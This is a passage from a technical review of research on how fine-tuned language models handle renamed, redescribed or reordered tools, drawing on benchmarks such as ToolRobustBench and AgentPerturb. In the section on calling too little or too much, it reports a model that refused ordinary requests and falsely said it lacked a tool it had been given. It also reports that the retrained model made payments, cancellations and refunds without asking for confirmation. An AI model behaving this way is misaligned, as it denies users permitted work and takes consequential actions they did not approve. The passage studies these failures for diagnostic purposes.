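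With random names, the RL model did clearly better than the other two. The SFT model retained slightly less of its performance than the untuned model on the distance tool, and more on the coordinates and ticket tools. The untuned model depended on names about as much as the SFT model did, so the gap between SFT and RL doesn't show that SFT caused the dependence.

These percentages also understate the damage, because most test queries don't need the tool that changed. In a separate test, Lv and colleagues made one tool at a time return nothing. When the distance tool returned nothing, the SFT model still answered 57.7% of the queries correctly. It did hardly better, at 60.2%, when the distance tool was instead given a random name, so it must have failed nearly every task that depended on that tool.

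The score with a dead tool can serve as a floor, *F*. If *A* is the accuracy with the original toolset and *B* the accuracy after renaming, then (*B* − *F*)/(*A* − *F*) estimates what fraction of the tool-dependent accuracy the model keeps. For the SFT model and the distance tool, this gives (60.23 − 57.73)/(82.27 − 57.73), or 10%.

| Tool given a random name | Untuned | SFT, step 800 | RL, step 280 |
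|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 22% | 10% | 84% |
| Coordinates | 29% | 31% | 99% |
| Adult ticket | 31% | 58% | 71% |

The estimates are rough. The dead-tool test offered a substitute tool, which the untuned and RL models sometimes called, so their true floors are probably lower and their true percentages somewhat higher. The untuned model's figures are also based on only 17 to 31 correct answers above the floor.

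### What a random name takes away

Even a model that has not memorised tool names is likely to do somewhat worse when they are replaced with random strings. A model can work out what a tool does and what input it takes from the name `calculate_distance_by_coords`, but with `Tool_a2fb` it has to get that information from a one-line description. A random string may also be harder to copy correctly. The drop in the untuned model's performance gives a rough idea of how large these effects are.

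A human control serves the same purpose, although people may read unfamiliar documentation more thoroughly than a small model does. If a tool's name contains information that its description leaves out, the tester can also add that information to the description before replacing the name.

*TabAgent* (Levy, Shlomov and colleagues, 2026) separated two effects of renaming that are hard to tell apart in a language model. It uses a small classifier, made of decision trees, to pick a shortlist of tools from a large catalogue, a job otherwise done by a language-model agent. The classifier learns from logs of the agent's successful runs. Its input for each tool includes the name, features based on the description, and a record of how the tool figured in earlier successful runs. The software looks up this record by the tool's name, so renaming a tool normally both changes the name in the input and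 loses the record.

For a task that needs *R* tools, the score is the share of them that appear among the classifier's top *R* choices. With the original names, the average score was 0.793. The researchers then renamed the tools at test time only, either keeping or discarding each renamed tool's usage record.

| New names | Usage record kept | Usage record lost |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals instead of underscores | 0.794 | 0.552 |
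| Synonyms | 0.792 | 0.364 |
| Random strings | 0.794 | 0.552 |

Renaming tools did no harm as long as the record was kept. Without the record, replacing names with synonyms was worse than replacing them with random strings. Levy and colleagues attribute this to the synonyms sharing words with other tools.

The harmlessness of random names also depended on the tool descriptions. When the researchers removed the description from the classifier's input but kept the usage record, random names lowered performance by 7.1 points. When they also removed a similarity score based on the description, so that only the name identified a tool, the drop grew to 13.8 points.

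These results come from a classifier and don't predict how much a language model would lose. A language model has no separate usage record that a developer could reattach to a new name. What it learned about a tool during fine-tuning is in its weights, and it may or may not use that knowledge when the tool has a new name. But the experiment does show that a large loss after renaming can come from knowledge stored under the old name, even when the text of the name contributes almost nothing.

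### A familiar name with a new description

The description trap avoids the problem of missing information because both the old tool and its replacement have meaningful names and accurate descriptions. The model only has to follow the descriptions.

For the ticket tool, the RL model did much better than the SFT model but no better than the untuned model. For the distance tool, both trained models retained less than the untuned one. Both did better than the untuned model only for the coordinates tool.

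The SFT model scored 51.6%, 57.1% and 40.8% in the three versions of the trap, about five points below its floor (its score when the same tool returned nothing), so it got no measurable benefit from the replacement tools. Its scores may be below the floor because a wrong value does more harm than an empty one. The SFT model probably beat the untuned model in the ticket version only because it answered more of the queries that don't need an adult ticket price. The RL model stayed 14 points above its floor for the ticket tool but fell just below it for the distance tool.

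Calls to the old tool give more direct evidence that an old association is at work:

| Old tool | Untuned | SFT, step 800 | RL, step 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 7.9% | 22.0% | 6.4% |
| Coordinates | 1.7% | 7.6% | 0.1% |
| Adult ticket | 1.6% | 23.4% | 4.8% |

SFT raised the rate for all three tools. The untuned model's low rates may slightly understate its tendency to call the old tools, because it fails many tasks before reaching the step that involves them. But the RL model solves more tasks than the SFT model and still calls the old tools much less often, so getting further through the tasks can't alone explain the SFT model's high rates.

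A model that calls the old tool may still have processed the new description. In one run that Lv and colleagues print, the model repeats the new description before making the call. It writes that neither place has a recorded location and that it will use the fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, then calls the old distance tool and gives the result, 300.0, as its answer.

### Does robustness fall as training continues?

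Lv and colleagues tested each model at several points during training and describe a consistent pattern in which "robustness declines as training steps increase". The results for the ticket version of the trap don't fit that description well.

| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy in the trap | Accuracy retained | Calls to the old tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 29.3 | 20.6 | 70.2 | 1.6 |
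| SFT, step 200 | 65.6 | 21.1 | 32.2 | 37.9 |
| SFT, step 400 | 80.8 | 37.3 | 46.1 | 24.2 |
| SFT, step 600 | 81.6 | 39.8 | 48.7 | 23.8 |
| SFT, step 800 | 82.3 | 40.8 | 49.6 | 23.4 |
| RL, step 40 | 54.0 | 44.2 | 81.9 | 1.0 |
| RL, step 80 | 73.6 | 60.6 | 82.3 | 2.2 |
| RL, step 160 | 81.8 | 63.6 | 77.8 | 4.2 |
| RL, step 240 | 91.5 | 64.4 | 70.4 | 4.6 |
| RL, step 280 | 91.4 | 64.3 | 70.4 | 4.8 |

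During the first 200 steps of SFT, accuracy retained falls and calls to the old tool rise, but both changes then partly reverse. RL fits the claim better, as its accuracy retained falls from 82% to 70% and its calls to the old tool slowly rise. However, its accuracy in the trap stays at about 64% between steps 160 and 280, while accuracy with the original toolset rises by almost ten points, so the later training helped only where the tools stayed the same.

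The trend varies by test. In the distance version of the trap, the SFT model's accuracy retained fell from 77.8% at step 200 to 61.2% at step 400 and then levelled off. With a random name for the coordinates tool, it rose throughout, from 63.6% to 83.2%. The step 200 figures are also less reliable than the others. At that step, the SFT model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% when only the call format changed, so its original score may be unusually low, which would inflate accuracy retained.

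### New rules, new sequences and a new domain

The new call format barely reduced the trained models' performance. Any memorisation of the old format evidently did not prevent them from following instructions for a new one.

A changed discount factor was harder for the SFT model. When the adult factor went from 0.5 to 0.1, it retained 83.7% of its accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the untuned model, while the RL model lost no accuracy. In one example from the paper, the tool returns a discounted price of 18.8, and the SFT model correctly states that the factor is 0.1 but then writes that 18.8 / 0.1 is 94.0 instead of 188. Lv and colleagues say that the model went back to the old factor of 0.5, but that would have given 37.6. Dividing by 0.2, the old factor for child tickets, gives 94. The model failed to apply the factor it had just stated, and a test that checked only the tool call would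 have counted this as a success.

Changing the sequence of calls caused the most difficulty. In training, three of the tools form a loop, in which a name gives coordinates, coordinates give a phone number and a phone number gives a name. The test reverses these dependencies. Both trained models retained about 48% of their accuracy, compared with 69% for the untuned model. This is the clearest case of RL making the model less adaptable. At step 400, the SFT model's absolute accuracy was also lower than the untuned model's, at 13.4% compared with 20.2%.

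Besides changing the order, the reversal renames at least one tool and may require two calls for a task that used to take one. The SFT model's score with the reversed tools also rose from 15.1% at step 600 to 39.7% at step 800, while its accuracy with the original toolset rose by less than one point. A single checkpoint is therefore a poor guide to how well a training method handles reversed dependencies.

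A less disruptive test added a shortcut, such as a tool that turned a phone number directly into coordinates, which had previously taken two calls. The SFT model retained 98% of its accuracy, but its call rate for the new tool was only 1.1%, compared with 11.7% for the untuned model and 14.5% for the RL model. The old route still worked, so accuracy alone could not show that the SFT model was repeating its training sequence.

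Finally, Lv and colleagues moved the whole sandbox from maps to medicine, changing the queries and replacing each tool with a counterpart that does the same kind of job. For example, `get_child_cost_by_name` became `get_vaccine_cost_by_name`. The SFT model retained 72.0% of its accuracy, well below the untuned model's 91.5% and the RL model's 96.2%. This loss is much bigger than any single synonym caused, perhaps because small losses on individual tools add up when all twelve change and many tasks need several of them. The SFT model still answered 59.2% of the medical queries correctly, compared with 26.8% for the untuned model, so much of what it had learned carried over.

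SFT made the model fragile in some respects, but the model still retained 91.4% of its accuracy when irrelevant chatter surrounded the queries and the tools stayed the same. The RL model retained 66.8% and the untuned model 47.7%.

### Changes that the tool itself announces

Sometimes a model learns of a change only when its call fails. In one test, the distance tool rejected the usual value for `mode` and returned a message that it now required `mode=3`. With messages of this kind, the untuned model retained 98% to 104% of its accuracy across the three tools, while the SFT model retained 68% to 71%. For the distance tool, the SFT model scored practically the same as when the tool returned nothing.

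In a printed run, the SFT model's output mentions that the mode is now 3 but wrongly explains this as the second place having become the main one. The model then looks up a phone number instead of repeating the call. The RL model repeats the call with the new value. It kept all its accuracy on two of the tools but only 75% of it on the distance tool, where it had lost none at step 80.

The SFT model was trained only on successful runs, so its training data had no examples of an error message followed by a correction. The RL model's training included errors and gave it an incentive to recover from them. This difference probably affects the renaming results too. When the distance tool had a random name, 9.5% of the SFT model's calls were invalid, against 5.3% of the RL model's. The SFT model made less than twice as many invalid calls but lost six times as many points of accuracy. Part of RL's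 advantage with renamed tools may therefore come from trying again after an error rather than from reading the schema correctly the first time. Scoring the first call separately from the final answer would show how large that part is.

To check whether the results depended on the sandbox, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service from the Chinese map company Amap and retrained both models. The RL model again retained more accuracy than the SFT model when names changed, and the SFT model again failed to follow corrections, so artificial tool responses probably did not cause the difference. However, the experiment covered only one 7-billion-parameter base model and a dozen tools. A model trained on thousands of tools would have had less opportunity to become dependent on any one name.

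## Ruling out other causes of failure

A fine-tuned model that fails on new tools may have memorised its training tools, or it may be repeating answers to familiar queries, declining requests it could handle, or writing good calls in a form the scorer can't read. Fine-tuning may also have damaged the model more broadly, and sometimes the test is wrong. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to identify the cause before changing the training data.

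### Memorised answers to queries

He et al. conclude that models memorise tools, based partly on an experiment in which they trained four models only on examples related to the test cases. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which each model chose the right tool. Ordinary fine-tuning used a set of queries with one correct tool each, while GenTool's full training added many examples in which the right answer to a query depends on which tools are available.

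| Model | Untuned | Ordinary fine-tuning | Test-related examples only | Full GenTool training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.02 | 31.63 | 16.32 | 86.31 |
| Phi-3.5 | 24.15 | 55.49 | 27.99 | 87.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.33 | 18.28 | 11.56 | 80.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.52 | 48.09 | 17.11 | 90.15 |

Three of the four models became worse at choosing tools than they had been before any fine-tuning. However, the way He and colleagues built the training examples suggests an explanation other than memorised tools. For example, the calendar assistant's question about 14 February might appear in training with no suitable tool, so that the correct output is `generate_response`. In the test, the same question comes with `calendar_agenda`, which answers it fully. Other training examples offer only a weaker tool, and the test adds a stronger one.

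| Test group | Trained answer to the query | Right answer in the test | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen query, unseen tool | No tool, or the weaker tool | A tool not offered in training | 2,996 |
| Seen query, seen tool | The weaker tool | The stronger tool | 3,072 |
| Unseen query, unseen tool | – | The stronger tool | 448 |
| Unseen query, seen tool | – | The weaker tool, or no tool | 728 |

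For every query seen in training, the trained answer is wrong in the test. These queries make up 6,068 of the 7,244 test cases, so a model that always repeated its trained answers could score at most 16.2%, even if it answered every new query correctly. The two Llama models scored 16.32% and 17.11%, and Mistral scored less. Memorised answers to queries could therefore explain most of the fall, even if the models remembered nothing about the tools.

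The overall scores don't prove this. Guessing at random among the five tools and `generate_response` would score 16.7%, so the Llama models might have been guessing. Mistral's 11.56% is too far below that to be chance, so something made it favour wrong answers. It may have been repeating trained answers, or the no-tool examples may have taught it to choose `generate_response` for almost everything, which would score 10% at most. Phi-3.5 can't have been repeating its trained answers throughout, because a score of 27.99% requires at least 850 correct answers to seen queries.

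According to He and colleagues, the full GenTool training includes the same misleading pairs, yet Mistral scored 80.28% after it. The pairs evidently do little harm when other training examples show that the answer depends on the toolset.

He et al. also put one related example in the prompts of GPT models, without training them. Tool selection scores fell from 48.61% to 31.75% for GPT-3.5 and from 75.87% to 68.96% for GPT-4o. They attribute this to memorisation too, but a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it is more likely that the models copied the example's answer even though it no longer fitted.

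A model that repeats a trained answer after the toolset has changed is still memorising, but it is memorising queries rather than tool names or schemas. To isolate this effect, a tester can retrain the model with the same tools and different queries, none of them in the test. If accuracy recovers, the old queries were the problem. Recording which wrong tool the model picks also helps, because a model that has memorised a query should give the trained answer for that query, whereas a model with a habit of declining should pick `generate_response` on new queries as well.

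### General damage and weak starting points

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data more than doubled Phi-3.5's accuracy but cut Mistral's by more than half. If the data only taught models to memorise tools, Phi-3.5 probably would not have improved so much.

Mistral had the highest score of the four models before fine-tuning and the lowest after every kind of fine-tuning in the table. He et al. used the same learning rate and four passes through the data for all the models. Those settings may have suited Mistral badly, so training could have damaged it whatever the examples contained. Repeating the run at several lower learning rates would test this.

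Another control is to measure skills unrelated to tools. *FinToolSyn* (2026) tests models on GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) before and after fine-tuning them on financial tools. All the scores changed by no more than two points. Stable scores make general damage a less likely explanation for a failure on new tools. The paper uses them as part of its case that the models learned to reason instead of memorising the dataset, but they don't show this, because a model could memorise every tool it saw and still do school mathematics. A closer control would ask the model to answer questions in plain text about a long schema, because choosing a tool depends on reading schemas and none of the three benchmarks tests that.

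The untuned model's score is just as necessary, but GenTool doesn't report it for two well-known fine-tuned models. On its test, ToolLLaMA chose the right tool in only 17.73% of cases, about the rate of random guessing, and GPT4Tools in 22.34%. GenTool suggests that the tools differ too much from those the models were trained on. That may be right, but without scores for the untuned LLaMA and Vicuna models, we can't tell whether fine-tuning helped or harmed performance on this test. For example, fine-tuning helped GPT4Tools a little if untuned Vicuna scores 15%, but did serious harm if it scores 40%.

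### Unfamiliar output format

Nearly all of ToolLLaMA's and GPT4Tools' outputs parsed correctly, so format errors don't explain the two models' low scores. A drop in format errors does explain part of Phi-3.5's improvement, since only 68.19% of its outputs parsed before ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 99.90% afterwards. If the scorer counted every unparseable output as wrong, 35% of the untuned model's parseable outputs were right (24.15 / 0.6819). Format would then account for about 11 of the 31 points gained. Mistral's outputs nearly all parsed both before and after fine-tuning, so the fall in its score must have another cause.

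The standard control is to score the same outputs again with a more lenient parser. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) did this for Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. The Berkeley leaderboard's parser found no valid call in any of the untuned model's answers, so the model scored 0% on every category that needs a call and 100% on the category where the right response is to call nothing. But the model was often writing calls as Python code or leaving out the required tags. With a parser that accepted those forms, it scored 24.7% on the leaderboard's standard single-turn calls. After fine-tuning, it scored 74.5% with the official parser, so about a third of the apparent gain came from format alone.

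Output that parses can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the choice of tool. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) sorts the errors that fine-tuned models make when a request needs several calls to different functions. A model trained on the ToolACE dataset failed to produce a parseable list in 2% of cases and chose a wrong function or value in 7%, but it made the wrong number of calls in 36%. The main fault was stopping too early, but someone who saw only the total error rate could easily blame the tools' names or schemas.

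### Calling too little or too much

Kovalenko and Redchych also describe a failure that looks very much like the model memorised its tools. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-4B on about 15,000 examples from public tool-use datasets and on worked solutions to about 3,000 tasks from a simulated office, which had 18 tools for email, calendars and the like. The model then solved 99.4% of new office tasks. But on the Berkeley leaderboard, with tools it hadn't trained on, its score for standard single-turn calls fell from 88.0% to 31.4%.

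The model had learned to refuse. It made no call for 374 of 400 simple Python requests, all of which the untuned model had answered with a call. In 255 cases, it replied that it had no access to the tool it had just received. Some of the public examples contained stock refusals of this kind, and the model had extended them to any request that looked like a computation. After the researchers removed those examples and limited the number of examples that open without a call, a newly trained model scored 84.8%. The first model could still use unfamiliar tools elsewhere, solving 79.0% of tasks in a simulated online shop, compared with 74.4% for the untuned model.

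As a side effect, removing the refusals made the model worse at declining requests that none of the offered functions fitted. The untuned model correctly declined 88.8% of these requests, but the retrained model declined only 75.0%. The retrained model tended to call whichever function was closest in topic. For example, when asked for an *external* rate of return, it called a tool that calculates the internal one. This fault would not show up in a test where every query has a correct tool.

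Kovalenko and Redchych then tried two ways to restore the model's ability to decline. Adding office tasks whose required tool was missing left the score at 75.0%. Adding 1,500 near misses, in which the offered tools matched the topic but couldn't do the job, raised it to 89.6%. So the model had lost a specific skill and needed the right kind of examples to regain it. However, the near misses also increased the number of payments, cancellations and refunds that the model made in the online shop without asking for confirmation, from 24 to 64 in 547 tasks.

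Testing whether a model declines to call irrelevant tools requires tools that closely resemble relevant ones. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) points out that most tests use irrelevant tools whose parameters don't fit the query, which makes them easy to reject. Models find it harder to decline when every detail of the request has a matching parameter. For instance, "Spider-Man" and "Canadian" fit the parameters `game_title` and `region` even if the user wants something the tool can't provide. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity*, every failure to decline involved a function that shared part of its name or parameters with the query, such as a call to `lawsuit_search` for a question about traffic laws in Texas.

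A low score on such a test isn't necessarily caused by fine-tuning. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that leading models declined irrelevant tools only 80.2% of the time on average, so a tuned model has to be compared with the same model before tuning. The kind of irrelevant tool a model calls can also help identify the cause. In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, a baseline model called tools that resembled its training tools more often than unfamiliar ones. Such a preference suggests that the model memorised its training tools, whereas a general inability to decline should affect both kinds about equally.

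### Wrong labels in the test

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert review of 496 results from four tool-use benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them, including 40 of the 200 from the Berkeley leaderboard. In one case from another benchmark, τ²-Bench, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of the other upcoming flights. The model correctly answered $708 ($402 plus $306), but the scorer failed it because the answer didn't contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights.

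Such errors don't all lower the score. Of the 11 wrong verdicts on τ²-Bench, eight failed a good run and three passed a bad one. Wrong labels also usually affect a model's scores both before and after fine-tuning, so they distort the difference between the scores less than they distort either score. The exception is when the same process produced the training and test labels, because fine-tuning can then teach the model to reproduce the errors. This is a risk with GenTool, since GPT-4o wrote the calls in both its training and test data. But an annotator found 93% of 200 GenTool examples valid in every respect, so bad labels can't account for anything close to Mistral's 34-point fall.

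*Switchcraft* (2026) describes a faster way to check the labels of a test set of 506 conversations than reviewing them all by hand. GPT-5 read each conversation, the available functions and the current label, then flagged labels as wrong and proposed corrections. A person accepted or rejected each correction, or edited the entry by hand. Nobody reviews a wrong label that GPT-5 does not flag, so it is worth also checking a random sample of the unflagged entries.

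### What uneven scores show about naming

Lin and colleagues suspected from uneven benchmark scores that models depend on the naming style of their training data. The table gives their full comparison of three fine-tuned models.

| Model | BFCL | API-Bank | Seal-Tools | Tool-Alpaca | NexusRaven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla-OpenFunctions-v2-7B | 79.1 | 62.5 | 91.1 | 51.3 | 68.4 |
| Granite-20B-FunctionCalling | 76.6 | 68.5 | 92.7 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
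| xLAM-7B | 79.4 | 72.5 | 76.9 | 59.0 | 57.5 |

BFCL reports accuracy and the other benchmarks report F1 scores, so only the rankings are comparable across benchmarks. xLAM-7B leads on three benchmarks and comes last on the other two, by 11 points on NexusRaven and 14 on Seal-Tools. Familiar naming could produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the benchmarks.

The smaller xLAM-1.3B chose functions better than xLAM-7B on both weak benchmarks, scoring 90.7 against 79.0 on Seal-Tools and 64.4 against 54.1 on NexusRaven. Lin and colleagues say that both models were trained on the same dataset, so an unfamiliar naming style should have affected both. The larger model might have memorised more of the dataset's naming style, or it might decline to call a function too often. On BFCL prompts that have a suitable function, xLAM-7B made a call 80.5% of the time and xLAM-1.3B 95.1%.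 This is only weak evidence that xLAM-7B declines too often, because the percentages are consistent with a set of only 41 prompts, in which case the gap would be six prompts.

Fine-tuning didn't make xLAM-7B worse on NexusRaven. The DeepSeek model it is based on scored 46.5 before fine-tuning, 11 points below xLAM-7B. When Lin and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model of the same size with their method, it reached 83.4, so xLAM's training left a lot of room for improvement. But their method both hides the tool names and adds examples with no suitable tool, and this comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

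The ranking of large general-purpose models also changes between benchmarks. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher than GPT-5.4 on BFCL (73.7% against 68.6%) but lower on NexusRaven (66.7% against 82.6%). The naming style of xLAM's training data is very unlikely to explain that reversal. Scores also depend on the mix of easy and hard queries. On Xu and colleagues' own benchmark, the proportion of requests that models handled fully rose by 15 to 21 percentage points when the share of easy queries was raised from 40% to 60%.

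Uneven scores are therefore a good reason to test for sensitivity to names, but they don't demonstrate it. The direct test is to rewrite the names in NexusRaven to match the style of xLAM's training data, changing nothing else. If xLAM-7B's score then rises much more than the untuned model's, naming was a large part of the problem.

### From results to likely causes

Several rows of this table can apply to the same model. All the comparisons assume that the untuned model has taken the same test.

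| Result | Likely cause | Check that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The model calls a familiar tool whose new description rules it out, more often than the untuned model does | Memorised tools | Count calls to the old tool, as Lv and colleagues did, and see whether they fall when the old tool has a new name |
| It fails on training queries when the toolset changes, but handles new queries for the same tools | Memorised queries | Retrain with the same tools and different queries |
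| It answers in prose or says it has no tool when one fits | Learned refusals | Remove stock refusals from the training data and retrain |
| It calls a tool when none fits, more often than the untuned model does | Lost ability to decline | Test with near misses, then add near misses to the training data |
| Its score rises sharply with a lenient parser | Unfamiliar output format | Report format errors separately from wrong tools and values |
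| It picks the right tools but makes too few or too many calls | Weak planning | Score single-call and multi-call requests separately |
| Its mathematics, coding or reading of long texts also gets worse | General damage from training | Retrain at a lower learning rate |
| The untuned model loses as much on the same new tools | Harder tools, or missing information | Compare schema lengths and add missing details to the descriptions |
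| Experts accept answers that the scorer rejects | Wrong labels or rigid scoring | Review failures and a sample of passes by hand |
| It ranks high on one benchmark and low on another | Not yet clear | Change only the names within one benchmark |

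## Testing large current models

Most of the controlled studies used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are much larger and have probably trained on far more tools, so they may depend less on any one tool name. Two benchmarks from 2026 test this by changing the tools offered to already trained models. The models performed well with meaningful new names, and less well with names that looked like codes.

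### New names and vaguer descriptions

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) introduces 40 small tools that run locally, such as `get_weather` and `rotate_api_key`, and tests seven models on 16 of them. Each task needs a single tool call. In one task, a user travelling from a hotel to an expo by metro asks for the route, not just the travel time. The model should call `calculate_route`, but the toolset also contains `estimate_travel_time`, which takes the same three parameters.

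The benchmark changes one part of the process at a time, and each change has a light, medium and heavy version. The table gives average success rates in per cent. With nothing changed, the average was 97.9%.

| What changes | Examples | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | A code-like name, a vaguer description, two tools made to look alike | 91.8 |
| The user's request | Indirect wording, a missing detail, a distraction, a contradiction | 77.3 |
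| Running the tool | A timeout, conflicting attempts, a vague error message | 68.8 |
| The tool's result | Renamed fields, missing data, an outdated value, a competing candidate | 45.5 |

The scorer traces each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong: choosing the tool, reading its schema, filling in the arguments, or handling the tool's output. A fifth stage records whether the whole task succeeded. If a model picks the wrong tool, the arguments it fills in will also be wrong, but the scorer attributes the failure to the choice of tool. In 35% of the failures after changes to names and descriptions, the visible error differed from its source. Wrong choices of tool account for 89% of those failures.

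Changing tool names and making descriptions vaguer affected the models about equally. They succeeded in 93.0% of cases with changed names and 92.7% with vaguer descriptions, a difference of three cases out of 1,008. They did slightly worse, at about 90%, when two tools were made to look alike.

Changed results lowered success much more, but the comparison is a little unfair because one type of change removes data that the answer depends on. In the heavy version of that change, a human annotator could recover at least part of the answer in only 35% of sampled cases. Excluding that type, success with changed results still averages only about 56%.

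The next table shows how each model did as the changes to names and descriptions became more severe.

| Model | Unchanged | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 93.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen-Plus | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 97.9 | 90.3 | 81.9 |
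| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8 | 98.6 | 87.5 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 72.9 |

In the light version, renamed tools get different but readable names. Five of the seven models made no mistakes in this version, so they can't have needed the exact names. In the heavy version, the new names look like internal codes, and every model lost accuracy. Nobody measured how well people do with the same altered toolsets, so we can't rule out that some of that loss is unavoidable.

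A small follow-up test supports the idea that the models lacked information about the tools. On 30 tasks with altered names and descriptions, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 21. When Zheng and colleagues printed plain aliases beside the altered names, it succeeded on all 30.

The untuned Qwen2.5-7B lost much more accuracy in the map sandbox. When a tool's name became a random string, the model lost at least two-thirds of the accuracy that depended on that tool. But many of the sandbox's tasks need several calls, and none of the seven models' tests used random strings.

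### What a loss after a changed description means

If a model chose tools only by name, rewriting their descriptions would not affect its performance. A large drop in performance after a rewrite is therefore evidence that the model used the descriptions. A small drop is harder to interpret, because a good name and a good description contain much of the same information, and the model may be able to choose correctly from either.

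| Loss after a meaningless name | Loss after a vaguer description | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Either one is enough |
| Large | Small | The model relies mainly on names |
| Small | Large | The model relies mainly on descriptions |
| Large | Large | The model needs both |

The averages in ToolRobustBench fit the first row best. A tester has to make a tool's name and description disagree to find out which one a model relies on more.

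*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested large models by making some descriptions false. It used 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents, which covers work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon, which covers long tasks in ordinary software. Ten models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, attempted each task in its original form and in 12 altered versions, which changed the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tools. The average score fell from 70.3 on the original tasks to 55.0 on the altered versions for APEX-Agents, and from 25.0 to 18.4 for Toolathlon. Among the five models with detailed scores on both benchmarks, changes to the tools were not the most damaging kind of change on either benchmark.

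The breakdown by type of tool change covers only Hunyuan-3-High, a Tencent model. The last column gives the loss as a number of tasks.

| Change | Example | Cases | Loss in points | Net tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | `read_text_file` supposedly reads only the listed file types | 19 | 21.1 | 4 |
| Allowed values changed | `list` is missing from a calendar tool's actions | 6 | 16.7 | 1 |
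| Fake tool added | A `zip_folder` tool that doesn't exist | 23 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Tool removed | `read_text_file` is missing from the toolset | 19 | 5.3 | 1 |

The rewritten descriptions were false, but the tools worked as before. A model that went by the name `read_text_file` would have tried the tool and found that it worked. Hunyuan's losses therefore suggest that it followed the descriptions rather than relying purely on names. Its successful runs also used about 98,000 more tokens on average than with the true descriptions.

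Xu and colleagues point out that a false description causes no error message, whereas a model can more easily detect or work around a missing tool. However, the contrast is only between a net loss of four tasks and a net loss of one. They call the comparison descriptive because the groups differ in size and contain different tasks.

Some of AgentPerturb's altered schemas give a tool a name that the software behind it doesn't accept. A model that copies the new name from the schema then gets an error, while one that uses the old name from memory does better, so a low score on AgentPerturb is not a sign of memorisation.

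General ability does not predict robustness well either. More capable models tended to lose less of their score, but with only ten models the trend could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash have almost the same capability rating, yet on APEX-Agents Pro lost 4.4% of its score and Flash lost 46.6%. When Zheng and colleagues changed names and descriptions, Flash did slightly better than Pro.

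Reading descriptions can also make a model easier to mislead. According to earlier work cited in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026), small edits to a description can strongly affect which tool a model selects. A model that reacts to a few attractive words is not relying on the tool's name, but it may not be choosing based on what the tool does either.

### Neutral names as a check on misleading ones

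Neither benchmark shuffles names among tools, the change that lowered GPT-4's performance most in RoTBench. Anyone with access to a model can check how much shuffled names mislead it by replacing all the names with neutral identifiers and rerunning the test.

*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) applies this check to RoTBench. It gives every tool an identifier based on its position in the list and leaves the descriptions unchanged. The gap in accuracy between the clean and altered toolsets narrowed for every model, in several cases by more than half. Misleading names probably caused much of the original gap, because neutral names carry no information about what a tool does and the model has to choose by description. The gap can also narrow because the score on the clean toolset falls, so testers should report both scores as well as the difference.

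### New first words for satellite tools

In *EO-GYM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) report one of the most stable results under renaming, though for a small model. They used LoRA to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model on 7,642 worked examples of satellite-image analysis with 35 tools. At test time they changed only the first word of each tool name, so that `get_object_bbox_by_sar_image` became `access_object_bbox_by_sar_image`.

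The model solved 65% of the test tasks on the first attempt with the old names and 66% with the new ones. Within three attempts, it solved 74% and 75%, respectively. The rate of failed calls didn't change.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the model learned what the tools do instead of memorising their names. The model clearly wasn't reproducing whole names from memory. But most of each name stayed the same, including the words that best describe the tool's function, so a model could have passed by learning to associate a query with unchanged words such as `object_bbox_by_sar_image`. The supervised model in the map sandbox also kept nearly all its accuracy when synonyms replaced the tool names, but it failed when a familiar name came with a new description.

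The same study tested transfer to other tools and questions. For each test, it trained a separate model on 384 to 764 examples. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at the first attempt.

| Training | Test | Test tasks | Untuned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding optical images from other dates | Finding multispectral images from other dates | 265 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Finding the radar image that matches an optical one | The reverse | 104 | 73.1 | 71.2 |
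| Questions about spatial relations | Questions about area and distribution | 114 | 41.2 | 51.8 |

The first test used no tools from training. Fine-tuning nearly doubled the model's score, but it still failed almost nine tasks in ten. The second test used a new tool, and the model solved two fewer tasks after fine-tuning than before, although it did better when allowed three attempts. The third mainly tests the model on new questions, since 109 of its 114 tasks follow a sequence of calls that also occurs in training.

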